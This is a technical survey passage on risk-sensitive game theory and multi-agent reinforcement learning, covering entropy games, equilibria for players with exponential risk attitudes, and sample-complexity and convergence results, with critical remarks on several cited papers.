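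Counting histories is the same as computing an exponential value. At each of People's positions, dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities, and the logarithm of that sum becomes a reward. The total weight of all histories is then the expected exponential of the total reward. In the Fibonacci game, the second state gives a reward of ln 2 and moves to the second or third state with equal probability, while the third state gives none. The mean reward per turn is 0.462, and the certainty equivalent per turn at γ = 1 is ln 1.618, or 0.481.

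Conversely, a turn-based game with costs c and risk parameter θ becomes an entropy game with weights exp(θc)P. The long-run average cost is (ln λ)/θ, where λ is the growth factor. A risk-averse player who minimises costs plays Despot, and the opponent plays Tribune.

In the equivalent average-payoff game described earlier, Tribune also chooses People's probabilities. In the Fibonacci game, suppose Tribune sets the probability of staying in the second state to q. The payment in that state is the entropy −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), and play spends a fraction 1/(2 − q) of its turns there. The average payment is highest at q = 0.618, where it is again 0.481.

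Akian and colleagues prove that every entropy game has a value from each starting state, and that both players have optimal deterministic stationary strategies. The result does not require the game to be irreducible, so it covers games in which the multiplicative Poisson equation has no positive solution. The average converges in these games because their recursion uses only finitely many exponentials, logarithms and arithmetic operations, and functions built this way cannot oscillate forever. For general recursions of this kind, the average may not converge.

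### Algorithms for entropy games

Let F(X) be the result of one backward step, where X lists the current values of Despot's states. In logarithmic form, the step is T(x) = ln F(exp(x)). T has the same monotonicity and shift properties as the certainty equivalent, and so does the recursion for ordinary average-payoff games. The operator approach derives results from these properties alone, so many of its results apply to both classes of games. For instance, if some vector z satisfies T(z) ≤ μ + z in every state, then the value is at most μ from every starting state, and z is a short certificate of this bound that anyone can check. The bounds in relative value iteration use the same fact.

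Comparing the value of an entropy game with a rational number is in NP and coNP, but whether it can be done in polynomial time is open. Akian and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for games in which Despot has a real choice in only a fixed number of states. For each combination of Despot's choices, the rest is a one-player problem that convex optimisation can solve. Their method does not give a similar result when Tribune, rather than Despot, has few choices. They also adapt policy iteration to entropy games. In tests on one-player problems, it was about ten times as fast as the earlier spectral simplex algorithm.

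*Universal Complexity Bounds Based on Value Iteration and Application to Entropy Games* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2022) studies how long value iteration must run before its strategies are exactly optimal. Pairs of strategies can give only finitely many values, so there is a smallest gap, called sep, between distinct values. Once the error is well below sep, a strategy that looks optimal must be optimal. For games whose value is the same from every starting state, the number of iterations is of order R/sep, up to a factor polynomial in the number of states, where R measures the size of the certificate vectors.

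The gap can be extremely small, but it is manageable if the matrices that count People's choices have a fixed rank, for example because People has only a few positions. Unweighted entropy games of fixed rank can then be solved in polynomial time. With weights, the time is polynomial in the numerical values of the weights rather than in their number of digits.

Dividing the logarithm of the count by the number of turns gives an approximation that converges slowly. In the Fibonacci game, the error after N turns is about 0.16/N, so an accuracy of one in a million takes about 160,000 turns. The logarithm of the ratio between successive counts reaches the same accuracy within 15 turns. *Solving irreducible stochastic mean-payoff games and entropy games by relative Krasnoselskii-Mann iteration* (Akian, Gaubert and colleagues, 2023) proves that this kind of speed-up is general in irreducible games.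 Its method generalises the relative value iteration described earlier by allowing any fixed weights in the average of x and T(x).

The number of iterations needed for an error of ε grows like |ln ε|, whereas the bound of Allamigeon and colleagues grows like 1/ε. For entropy games, the proof uses the Birkhoff–Hopf theorem, which says that multiplying two vectors by a positive matrix shrinks the largest difference between their logarithms, measured up to an additive constant. An exact solution takes time of order (1 + A/m)ᵏ, where m is the smallest number of parallel transitions between two different states, A measures how many continuations People has, and k is at most the number of states. Even with A = m, this is about a million for k = 20, so the method is fast only if every state can reach every other in a few steps.

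The exact results for entropy games assume integer weights. The weights exp(θc)P of a cost game are usually irrational, and they can be scaled to integers only in special cases, such as when exp(θ) and the probabilities are rational and the costs are integers. For other games, the solutions have to be approximated.

### Several players with separate risk parameters

*Finding equilibria* studies turn-based games with any number of players, each with a separate γᵢ. The players receive rewards only when the game reaches a terminal state, and everyone gets 0 if it never does. Because each player receives just one payment, risk attitudes can be built into the payments. One replaces each reward x of player i with

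uᵢ(x) = (exp(γᵢx) − 1)/γᵢ,

which rises with x and leaves 0 unchanged. The entropic equilibria of the original game are exactly the ordinary Nash equilibria of the new one. In the lottery with a prize of 40, the sure payment of 1 becomes 0.95 for a player with γ = −0.1, and the lottery has a mean of 0.25. At γ = 0.1, the figures are 1.05 and 13.4, so the player takes the lottery.

If rewards are non-negative, one can rescale each player's payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and treat them as probabilities of reaching a target. A known theorem for games with such targets then gives a pure-strategy equilibrium for any risk parameters. Unlike in the two-player game, these strategies may depend on the history, because players may have to punish someone who deviated.

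A designer usually wants to know more, such as whether some equilibrium gives every player at least a certain amount. No algorithm can answer this question for all games. Ummels and Wojtczak proved this for games with ten or more risk-neutral players, and their proof also works when all strategies must be pure. The result also holds for risk-averse players, because players in the games in their proof either win or lose, and with only two outcomes every γ ranks strategies by the chance of winning.

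The question becomes decidable if players may use only stationary strategies. The algorithm guesses which moves have positive probability, then writes polynomial conditions for the players' values and for the best that each could achieve by deviating. For base e, *Finding equilibria* still relied on Schanuel's conjecture. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) uses the work of Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti to remove this assumption when the risk parameters are rational, with a triply exponential time bound. If the base is also rational, the problem is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. A negative answer rules out only stationary equilibria, so an equilibrium that relies on punishment may still meet the bounds.

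The conditions printed in Brice's thesis need two corrections. They assign the value 1 to a game that never ends, although uᵢ(0) = 0. They also omit some deviations when rewards can be negative. Suppose a player can leave a state for a reward of −5 or stay there forever for 0. Under the printed conditions, leaving counts as a best response because they do not assign a value to staying. Requiring a value of at least 0 wherever the deviating player can avoid all terminal states fixes this.

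### Extreme pessimists and optimists

*Finding equilibria* takes the players' risk parameters to their limits, which gives a problem that is decidable even when all strategies are allowed. Under what the paper calls the extreme risk measure, an extreme pessimist values a strategy at the worst reward that has positive probability, and an extreme optimist at the best.

For non-negative rewards, a stationary equilibrium always exists, and a simple algorithm finds it. Take two pessimists who move in turn around a cycle. Either can leave it, in which case the one who leaves gets 1 and the other gets 2. If neither ever leaves, both get 0. The algorithm works as follows:

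1. Let all players randomise over all their moves. In the example, each player might be the one who leaves, so both value the game at 1.
2. Look for a pessimist who can guarantee more by avoiding some moves. If the second player never leaves, the first eventually will, and the second gets 2 for certain.
3. Delete the moves that this player should avoid, and repeat until no pessimist can gain.

In the example, the algorithm stops after one deletion. The first player leaves and gets 1, since staying forever would give 0. The algorithm never needs to delete an optimist's move. When everyone randomises, every terminal state that the remaining moves can reach has positive probability, so each optimist already expects the best of them. Each round removes at least one move, so with m moves and p pessimists the running time is of order m²p.

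Deciding whether some equilibrium gives the players values within given bounds is NP-complete, even if all players are pessimists and rewards are non-negative. This result and the one for optimists below also hold with negative rewards. Membership in NP requires a short description of an equilibrium, even though the equilibrium's original strategies may depend on the whole history.

The two players in the cycle cannot both value the game at exactly 1. Each would have to be the one who leaves with positive probability, so at least one of them would have to randomise. But that player randomises in private and can always pretend that the outcome was in their favour. Both players can value the game at 1 if a public chance move first decides who starts. They can then agree that the starter leaves, and anyone who refuses faces an opponent who never leaves.

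A pessimist gains from a deviation only if it improves the worst outcome across all branches of play. To hold a player's value at 1, an equilibrium therefore needs only one branch of positive probability on which the player gets 1 and cannot do better. Brice calls this anchoring the player. The equilibrium strategies must track which players the current branch has to anchor, and when play splits at random, they divide this group among the new branches. With p players, at most 3p − 2 different groups can occur. An equilibrium with the same values therefore exists with at most 3np − 2n + p + 1 memory states, where n is the number of states in the game. For 10 states and 3 players, this is 74. A computer can check a description of such an equilibrium in polynomial time.

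The problem remains NP-complete if strategies must be pure, stationary or both. If all players are optimists, the problem is PTIME-complete, meaning it can be solved in polynomial time and is as hard as any problem in that class.

This simplicity has a drawback, because the extreme measure ignores how likely each possible outcome is. A pessimist is indifferent between a sure 0 and a lottery that pays 100 with probability 0.99 and otherwise 0. Either choice is an equilibrium in a one-player game, but a player with any finite γ strictly prefers the lottery. An equilibrium under the extreme measure can therefore include choices that no player with a finite γ would make.

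Pessimists can also expect outcomes that exclude each other. Brice describes a hacker who might break into a bank's server or a shopping site, but never both. The bank and the shopping site each plan as if they will be the victim. But pessimists ignore events of probability zero. If a player leaves a cycle with probability 1/2 on every round, even a pessimist expects the cycle to end. In a model that treats chance as a hostile player, the cycle could continue forever.

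### Negative rewards

*Finding equilibria* conjectured that equilibria also exist when rewards can be negative, both for finite risk parameters and for the extreme measure. Brice's thesis still lists both as conjectures. However, the conjecture for finite risk parameters follows from Thuijsman and Raghavan's 1997 proof that turn-based games with average rewards have pure equilibria for any number of players. A game with terminal rewards becomes such a game if each terminal state gives its reward at every step forever, and replacing each reward x with uᵢ(x) accounts for the players' risk attitudes.

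The argument is short. For each player i, consider the zero-sum game against all the others, and let wᵢ(s) be its value from state s. This game has optimal strategies that are deterministic and memoryless, whatever the signs of the rewards. The equilibrium works as follows:

1. Every player follows their own optimal strategy from this zero-sum game. From any state s, player i then gets at least wᵢ(s).
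2. If player i departs from it, everyone sees this at once, because the strategies are deterministic and players move in turn. The others then switch to the strategy that holds player i down to the zero-sum value.
3. If the departure is a move from s to s′, player i gets at most wᵢ(s′) afterwards. This is no more than wᵢ(s), because the move to s′ was available in the zero-sum game too. The departure therefore does not pay.

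The same steps work for extreme pessimists and optimists, since the corresponding zero-sum games also have deterministic memoryless optimal strategies. The equilibrium strategies depend on the history, because players must remember who deviated. Brice's stronger conjecture that a stationary equilibrium always exists under the extreme measure therefore remains open.

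## Learning equilibria from repeated episodes

The methods described so far require known transition probabilities. Players who don't know them have to learn them from play, which is difficult because rare outcomes can dominate the exponential value but seldom appear in the data.

### Regret when players differ in risk attitude

Fei and Xu (2024), in *Taming Equilibrium Bias in Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give what they believe are the first finite-sample guarantees for several players under the exponential criterion. Earlier work, such as Huang and colleagues' on nested measures, had proved convergence without a rate. In Fei and Xu's setting, M players play K episodes of H steps each, with finitely many states and actions and a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. Player i evaluates the undiscounted total reward by its certainty equivalent, using a personal risk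 parameter γᵢ that can be positive or negative. Nobody knows the transition probabilities or rewards in advance. Learning is by self-play, meaning that a single algorithm assigns strategies to all players before each episode and observes everything that happens.

Write gᵢ(π) for the most that player i could gain, in certainty equivalent, by deviating alone from the strategies π. If the players use πᵏ in episode k, the ordinary regret is

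Regret(K) = Σₖ maxᵢ gᵢ(πᵏ).

Regret is zero only if every episode's strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A regret of 500 after 10,000 episodes means the best available deviation would have gained 0.05 per episode on average. In most results, regret grows like √K, where K is the number of episodes, so halving the average gain takes four times as many episodes.

The theory of this regret revolves around the factor

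Φ(γ) = (exp(|γ|H) − 1)/(|γ|H),

which tends to 1 for a risk-neutral player. With H = 10 it is about 1.7 at |γ| = 0.1 and 2,200 at |γ| = 1. Fei and Xu state that for any algorithm there is a game in which the expected regret is at least of order Φ(γ\*)·H√K, up to logarithmic factors, where γ\* is the parameter of the most risk-sensitive player.

In the game behind this bound, only that player's first action matters. It leads either to a reward of 1 at every remaining step or to no reward. For a risk-averse player, the bad outcome has probability about exp(−|γ\*|(H − 1)), and the two actions differ slightly in that probability. With H = 10 and γ\* = −1, the bad outcome happens about once in 8,100 episodes. It lowers the mean reward by only 0.001 but lowers the certainty equivalent from 9 to 8.3. The learner needs many episodes with the bad outcome to identify which action makes it more likely.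 The same difficulty arises for a risk-seeking player when the high reward is the rare outcome.

The theorem proves less than it appears to. It requires ln K to be at least of order exp(|γ\*|(H − 1)). Taken at face value with H = 10 and |γ\*| = 1, this means that K has more than 3,500 digits. For such K, the logarithmic factors that the bound ignores can be as large as Φ itself. A lemma in the same proof avoids this condition and gives a regret of order

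√K · (exp(|γ\*|(H − 1)/2) − exp(−|γ\*|(H − 1)/2))/|γ\*|.

In the example, this lemma gives a bound of only about 130,000 episodes, which is about 10 times its risk-neutral limit rather than 2,200 times. The exponential growth is real, but the proved rate is roughly exp(|γ\*|H/2).

### Dividing by each player's factor

Fei and Xu show with an example that an algorithm can look nearly optimal against a regret lower bound of Φ(γ\*)·H√K even when the less risk-sensitive players fail completely. The example has one state, and each player's reward depends only on that player's own action. A good action gives a reward of Φ(γ\*)/√K per step, and a bad one gives zero.

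Suppose two players have |γ| = 0.1 and |γ| = 1, with H = 10 and about 485 million episodes. The good action gives a reward of 0.1 per step, or 1 per episode. If the second player always chooses the good action and the first always chooses the bad one, the regret is 485 million, which is exactly Φ(γ\*)·H√K. The algorithm therefore counts as nearly optimal even though the first player has learned nothing. If that player had learned alone, its regret could have been about 1,300 times smaller.

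Ordinary regret does record this failure, since it adds 1 in every episode. The fault lies in the yardstick, which allows every player as much regret as the hardest player to satisfy. Fei and Xu therefore propose the risk-balanced regret,

Σₖ maxᵢ gᵢ(πᵏ)/Φ(γᵢ),

and compare it with H√K. In the example it is about 282 million, against a yardstick of 220,000, so the failure is obvious.

Dividing each player's gap by Φ makes the comparison fairer, but it does not make a risk-sensitive player's problem any easier. With H = 10, a normalised gap of 0.01 allows the player with |γ| = 1 an actual gap of 22, although the total reward can never exceed 10. Multiplying such a guarantee by each player's Φ shows whether it is still informative.

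### The self-play algorithm

The algorithm can aim for three kinds of equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action at random and privately recommends to each player their part of it, and no player gains by disobeying after seeing the recommendation. A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no player gains by deciding beforehand to ignore the mediator. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated one. (The paper states these inclusions the wrong way round.)

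Each episode proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts of past transitions.
2. Work backwards from the last step. For every player, state and joint action, calculate an optimistic and a pessimistic exponential value by adding or subtracting a margin for estimation error. The margin shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits.
3. In each state, form a one-step game from the optimistic values and solve it for the chosen kind of equilibrium.
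4. Play the resulting strategies and update the counts.

Optimism encourages players to try actions they know little about. It means adding the margin to the exponential value for a risk-seeking player and subtracting it for a risk-averse one. Adding the margin for a risk-averse player would make that player avoid untried actions.

With high probability, the risk-balanced regret is at most of order √(K H⁴ S² A), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A the number of joint actions. The algorithm needs about H⁴S²A/δ² episodes to bring the normalised gap below δ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an actual gap of 0.1 with H = 10 takes about 3 million × S²A episodes if every player has |γ| = 0.1, and about 5 trillion × S²A if one player has |γ| = 1. A also grows exponentially with the number of players.

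The algorithm returns the strategies from the episode with the smallest gap between optimistic and pessimistic values. As printed, it measures each episode's gap as the largest among the players, without dividing each player's gap by Φ(γᵢ). The most risk-sensitive player can therefore dominate the choice of episode, which is the bias the new regret was meant to remove. Dividing by Φ(γᵢ) before taking the largest gap would fit the guarantee better.

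The third step also involves solving one-step games, and the bound covers only the number of episodes, not the time needed to solve these games. Linear programming finds their correlated and coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time, and it still applies here because the exponential value is linear in the joint distribution of actions. No polynomial-time method is known for finding Nash equilibria in general-sum games.

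### Is the exponential cost unavoidable?

Consider the simplest possible learning task, which is to estimate one certainty equivalent from N independent totals that lie between 0 and L. For large N, the standard error is about

(1/|γ|) × (standard deviation of exp(γX))/(E[exp(γX)] √N).

In the worst case, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is (exp(|γ|L/2) − exp(−|γ|L/2))/2. With L = 10, a standard error of 0.1 then requires:

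| \|γ\| | Episodes |
|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 2,700 |
| 0.5 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 550,000 |

At γ = −1, the worst case is a total of 10 that drops to 0 about once in 22,000 episodes, so 550,000 episodes contain only about 25 disasters. Better analysis of the data cannot make up for disasters that have not yet occurred, so the need for many episodes is unavoidable in the worst case. The number needed depends on |γ| times the range of the total. It is small when that product is around 1, and it can be much smaller than the worst case if no rare outcome dominates the tilted distribution.

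The required number of episodes grows like exp(|γ|L), which matches the lemma's lower bound on regret. Fei and Xu's upper bound corresponds to exp(2|γ|L). Their proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of the exponential value, even though the variance is much smaller than that range suggests. The lower bound is therefore likely closer to the truth.

A gap of the same kind appears for the nested criterion with a single player. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* assumes a simulator that can draw the next state for any state and action. With discount factor β, S states and A actions, learning the optimal values to within δ takes, up to logarithmic factors,

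- at most about SA exp(2|γ|/(1 − β))/(γ²(1 − β)²δ²) samples,
- at least about SA exp(|γ|/(1 − β))/(γ²δ²) samples in the worst case.

For β = 0.9, the two exponentials are about 490 million and 22,000 when |γ| = 1, but only 7.4 and 2.7 when |γ| = 0.1. The lower bound is the same for learning a good policy, and the upper bound is larger by a factor of at most 1/(1 − β)². The formulas are useful only when |γ|/(1 − β) is not small, because both become infinite as γ tends to zero, even though the risk-neutral problem needs only about SA/((1 − β)³δ²) samples.

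So learning under the nested criterion still requires an exponential amount of data. The lower bound also applies to games, because a one-player problem is a game in which everyone else has a single action. A similar upper bound should hold for zero-sum games, with A as the number of action pairs. The nested recursion is a contraction, so errors in the estimated certainty equivalents change the value of the game by at most 1/(1 − β) times their size. When players have separate rewards, a small error can move them to a different equilibrium with quite different values. A guarantee then has to bound how much a player can gain by deviating, as Fei and Xu's does, instead of the error in a value.

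### Equilibria that are easier to compute

Mazumdar and colleagues address the computational problem by changing the players' objectives. In their risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, which also appeared in the work on collaborating agents, each player is averse to the randomness of the opponents' play and does not optimise perfectly. In a one-step game with two players, player 1 chooses a mixed action μ to maximise

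ρ(Σₐ μ(a) r₁(a, b); γ₁) + ε₁ Σₐ ln μ(a),

where γ₁ is negative and the certainty equivalent is over player 2's random action b, as in the aggregate treatment of mixing. The second term, a log barrier, falls to minus infinity if any action has probability zero. Player 1 therefore chooses better actions more often but never excludes a worse one. Economists call this a quantal response and use it to model bounded rationality.

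The main theorem says that if

ε₁|γ₁| · ε₂|γ₂| ≥ 1,

then the players can find such an equilibrium by no-regret learning, whatever the rewards are. A learning rule has no regret if its average performance eventually matches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Many simple rules have this property, including some forms of gradient ascent.

The proof uses the dual formula to replace each player's risk aversion with an imagined adversary, who chooses a distribution p over the real opponent's actions, so the game now has four players. No-regret learning always leads average play to a coarse correlated equilibrium, but in most games the players' average strategies do not form an equilibrium. In this four-player game, they do if the terms that link the two real players are weak enough.

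The link is the relative-entropy penalty for player 1's adversary, which depends on player 2's mixed action ν through −(1/|γ₁|) Σ p(b) ln ν(b). Player 2's log barrier contains the same logarithms with weight ε₂. Since p(b) ≤ 1, a log barrier with weight 1/|γ₁| is enough to offset the penalty's curvature. The parameter condition combines this requirement with the matching one for the other player.

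This is why the paper's guarantee covers exponential risk, but only with the log barrier. Reinforcement learning programs more often use entropy to reward randomising, and its curvature is too weak to offset the penalty when an action's probability is near zero. For entropy bonuses, the paper's guarantee instead uses reverse relative entropy as the penalty, which corresponds to a different risk measure.

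Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, weaken the condition to

16 ε₁ε₂|γ₁γ₂| > 1

and prove that the equilibrium is then unique. If both players have ε = 0.2, the original condition requires |γ| of at least 5, and the new one requires |γ| above 1.25.

Making the equilibrium unique can eliminate the one that both players prefer. The earlier stag hunt with rewards of 4, 3 and 0 has two pure Nash equilibria, and both players prefer the one where they both hunt stag. With γ = −1 and ε = 0.3 for both players, the new condition holds, and in the unique equilibrium each hunts stag with a probability of only about 0.10.

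For n players, the theorem requires each εᵢ to be at least the sum of 1/|γⱼ| over the other players, so the required randomising grows with the number of players. It also requires the penalty to be jointly convex in the adversary's distribution and the opponents' strategies. Relative entropy can fail this test when several opponents mix independently. Suppose two opponents either both play heads or both play tails, and the adversary's distribution matches their play. The penalty is zero in both cases. Averaging the cases gives an adversary's distribution with probability 1/2 on both heads and 1/2 on both tails, while each opponent independently plays heads or tails with equal probability. The relative entropy is then ln 2, but joint convexity would require it to be zero. The theorem therefore does not cover entropic players in every game with three or more players.

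Mazumdar and colleagues also compare their equilibrium with how people played 13 matching-pennies games in laboratory experiments. For each game, they found parameters that satisfy their condition and reproduce average play to within 1%. This is weak evidence for the model, because they had four parameters to fit the two numbers that describe average play in a two-by-two game.

### A different equilibrium from the one for total rewards

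A quantal response equilibrium of a game with a fixed number of steps can be computed by solving a one-step game in every state, starting from the last step. Players can also apply a risk measure to the random next state, but even then the result is not the kind of equilibrium that Fei and Xu study. Fei and Xu's players exponentiate the total reward they actually receive, including the effects of their own randomising. A quantal response player instead averages over their own actions, applies the certainty equivalent separately at each step, and gets a bonus for randomising.

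We also cannot reach the original equilibrium by letting the bonus shrink. If both players have γ = −1 and the same ε, even the weaker condition requires ε above 0.25. As ε tends to zero, |γ| must grow without limit, and as γ tends to zero, ε must grow without limit. The guarantee therefore excludes perfectly rational players with a moderate γ and risk-neutral players with a small bonus.

The change of objective helps with rare events when a player is averse only to the opponents' mixing and the algorithm knows their mixed actions. The algorithm can then calculate the tilted distribution directly instead of waiting for rare outcomes. If the player is averse to chance in the transitions, the problem of estimating rare events returns. The paper's guarantee for estimated transition probabilities requires a penalty that changes at a bounded rate with those probabilities, which excludes relative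 entropy. Its printed sample size also cannot be right, because it grows only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks, while estimating a probability to within δ takes on the order of 1/δ² samples.

### Stationary strategies and large state spaces

Zhang and Mazumdar extend the approach to discounted infinite-horizon games, where even stationary coarse correlated equilibria are hard to compute. Their players are averse to the risk from opponents' mixing but take ordinary expectations over transitions. Under a strong form of their condition, the equilibrium of each one-step game is Lipschitz continuous in the payoffs, which makes the whole recursion a contraction for suitable penalties. With relative entropy and a log barrier, they prove this only for discount factors below some threshold, so the theorem may not cover patient entropic players.

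The algorithm is an actor-critic method, in which the actor adjusts the strategies and the critic estimates the values of joint actions. The actor learns faster than the critic, the reverse of the usual arrangement, so that the strategies stay close to the equilibrium of the current estimates and the algorithm can use the contraction. The expected squared distance from the equilibrium falls geometrically to a level proportional to the step size if the step size is constant, and tends to zero if the step size steadily decreases. The proof assumes that players keep visiting every state and trying every action, and the method needs access to the opponents' strategies.

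In a small inspection game, gradient descent failed to converge for risk-neutral players. With ε = 0.2 it converged, and faster for higher risk aversion. A larger test used a game of tag in which two agents chase a third, whose strategy is fixed. Over five runs, the final rewards were:

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse actor-critic | 36.74 | 2.65 |
| MAPPO | 35.50 | 4.91 |
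| MADDPG | 30.20 | 9.53 |

MAPPO and MADDPG are standard multi-agent learning algorithms. The lead over MAPPO is only half a standard error, which is too small to conclude that risk aversion raises the reward. The smaller spread is more interesting, and the risk-averse version also had steadier learning curves than a risk-neutral version of the same algorithm. But there were only five runs, and some experiments used parameters that don't satisfy the theorem's condition.

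For games with too many states to list, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* describes each state and joint action by d features and assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in them. The main term of its regret bound is of order LB√(K d³H³), which does not include the number of states. Here B bounds the size of the values, and L measures how much the treatment of chance magnifies errors. Another term grows in proportion to K and contains the errors from estimating risk and solving the one-step games.

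The bound has no exponential factor because its second term takes as given the error in estimating the risk that comes from chance. For an entropic player, the earlier lower bounds suggest that keeping this error small can take exponentially many episodes.

The paper also treats the equilibrium as unique because each player's objective is strongly concave in that player's own strategy, but this does not guarantee uniqueness. Suppose two players each receive 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise, with γ = −1 and an entropy bonus of weight 0.1. Both objectives are strongly concave, but the game has one equilibrium in which both players almost always choose the first action and another in which both almost always choose the second. The stability results therefore need a parameter condition like Zhang and Mazumdar's.

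Besides the stag hunt described earlier, the experiments include Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. When the partner took a fixed action with probability 0.3 instead of following its strategy, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80% of their return. Less risk-averse agents, risk-neutral quantal response agents and agents trained to play Nash equilibria kept less than 40%. Moderately risk-averse agents also earned about two to three times as much as unfamiliar partners trained to play Nash equilibria when the two were paired. This ratio does not show how well the two agents cooked together.

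In the paper's formulas, a larger τ means more risk aversion, but in its discussion of the experiments, a smaller τ does. The stag hunt results fit the discussion, since agents with a small τ settled on hare. The code may therefore use the inverse of the τ in the formulas, and readers who want to reuse the settings will need to check this first.
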